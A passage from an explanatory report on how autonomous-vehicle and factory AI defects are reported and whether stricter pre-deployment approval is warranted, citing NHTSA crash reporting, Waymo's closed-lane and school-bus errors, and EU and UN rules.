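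| Safety defect in a product | Public recall report | Depends on the product |

NHTSA publishes the crash reports, though companies can ask it to withhold some details. OSHA publishes information about severe injuries, but employers don't have to state whether a learned model was involved. A parts factory must tell its customer about a defective brake if their contract requires it, and the public may then learn of the defect through the carmaker's recall.

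Crash reports also leave out errors that don't end in a collision. Waymo's 24 reported entries into closed lanes involved no collision, so none required a crash report. The public learned of them through recall filings, the news and the state's permit action. In May 2026, NHTSA decided not to require reports of near misses because of the extra work. It estimates that the existing reports take all companies together 19,208 hours a year, or about ten full-time jobs. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory incident reporting essential to the agency's work.

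Requiring fleets to report a short list of dangerous errors, such as entering a closed lane or passing a loading school bus, would reveal a pattern before the first collision. This would add little work for a fleet that already records its drives, whereas requiring reports of every hard brake would produce many trivial ones.

Factories in Europe may have to report more from 2028, because the requirements that the Commission must transfer to the Machinery Regulation include the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. Those reports go to the authorities, not the public, and won't cover ordinary losses from scrap.

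### Stricter approval before deployment

Supporters of stricter approval argue that the US system lets companies discover defects on public roads. People who drive, walk or work there didn't agree to take part, and road workers in a closed lane can do little to protect themselves. Shared software increases the risk because one bad release can reach thousands of cars within weeks. An outside reviewer might also notice a weak step the company overlooked, such as the assumption that a new prediction method would leave the school-bus rule unaffected.

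A common reply is that delay also leads to deaths. On city streets, Waymo's cars have had about one fewer serious crash per 5 million miles than human drivers would have had. If a fleet with that record drove 10 million miles a month, holding it back for six months would mean about 12 more serious crashes. This argument is strong for a company with such a record in similar conditions, but it doesn't apply to a new company or one that moves onto freeways where it has little experience.

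Approval can also slow repairs. After Waymo decided to release its school-bus software early, it took 18 days to install it in every car. If a regulator had taken three months to review each release, the cars would have kept the error all autumn or stopped driving. Security repairs would be even more urgent, because attackers can study a weakness while the company waits for permission.

The European Union's postponement of its own AI rules suggests that regulators may not be able to judge the evidence either. If they can't, approval could give the public false confidence. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the UN rules a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

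California's experience supports a narrower kind of approval. Before permitting freeway driving, the state could have required a safety case for closures, including results for unannounced closures and a limit on how often cars could enter closed sections before freeway driving was automatically suspended. Regulators would then focus on reviewing new roads, new vehicles and major software changes, while a company could restrict its cars or install an urgent repair immediately and report it afterwards.

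In factories, the owner of a model that sorts parts behind a fence pays for most of its errors, so the owner has good reason to test it. The case for an outside assessment is much stronger for a camera that replaces a light curtain, even if the model never changes after sale, because workers can't judge its error rate themselves.
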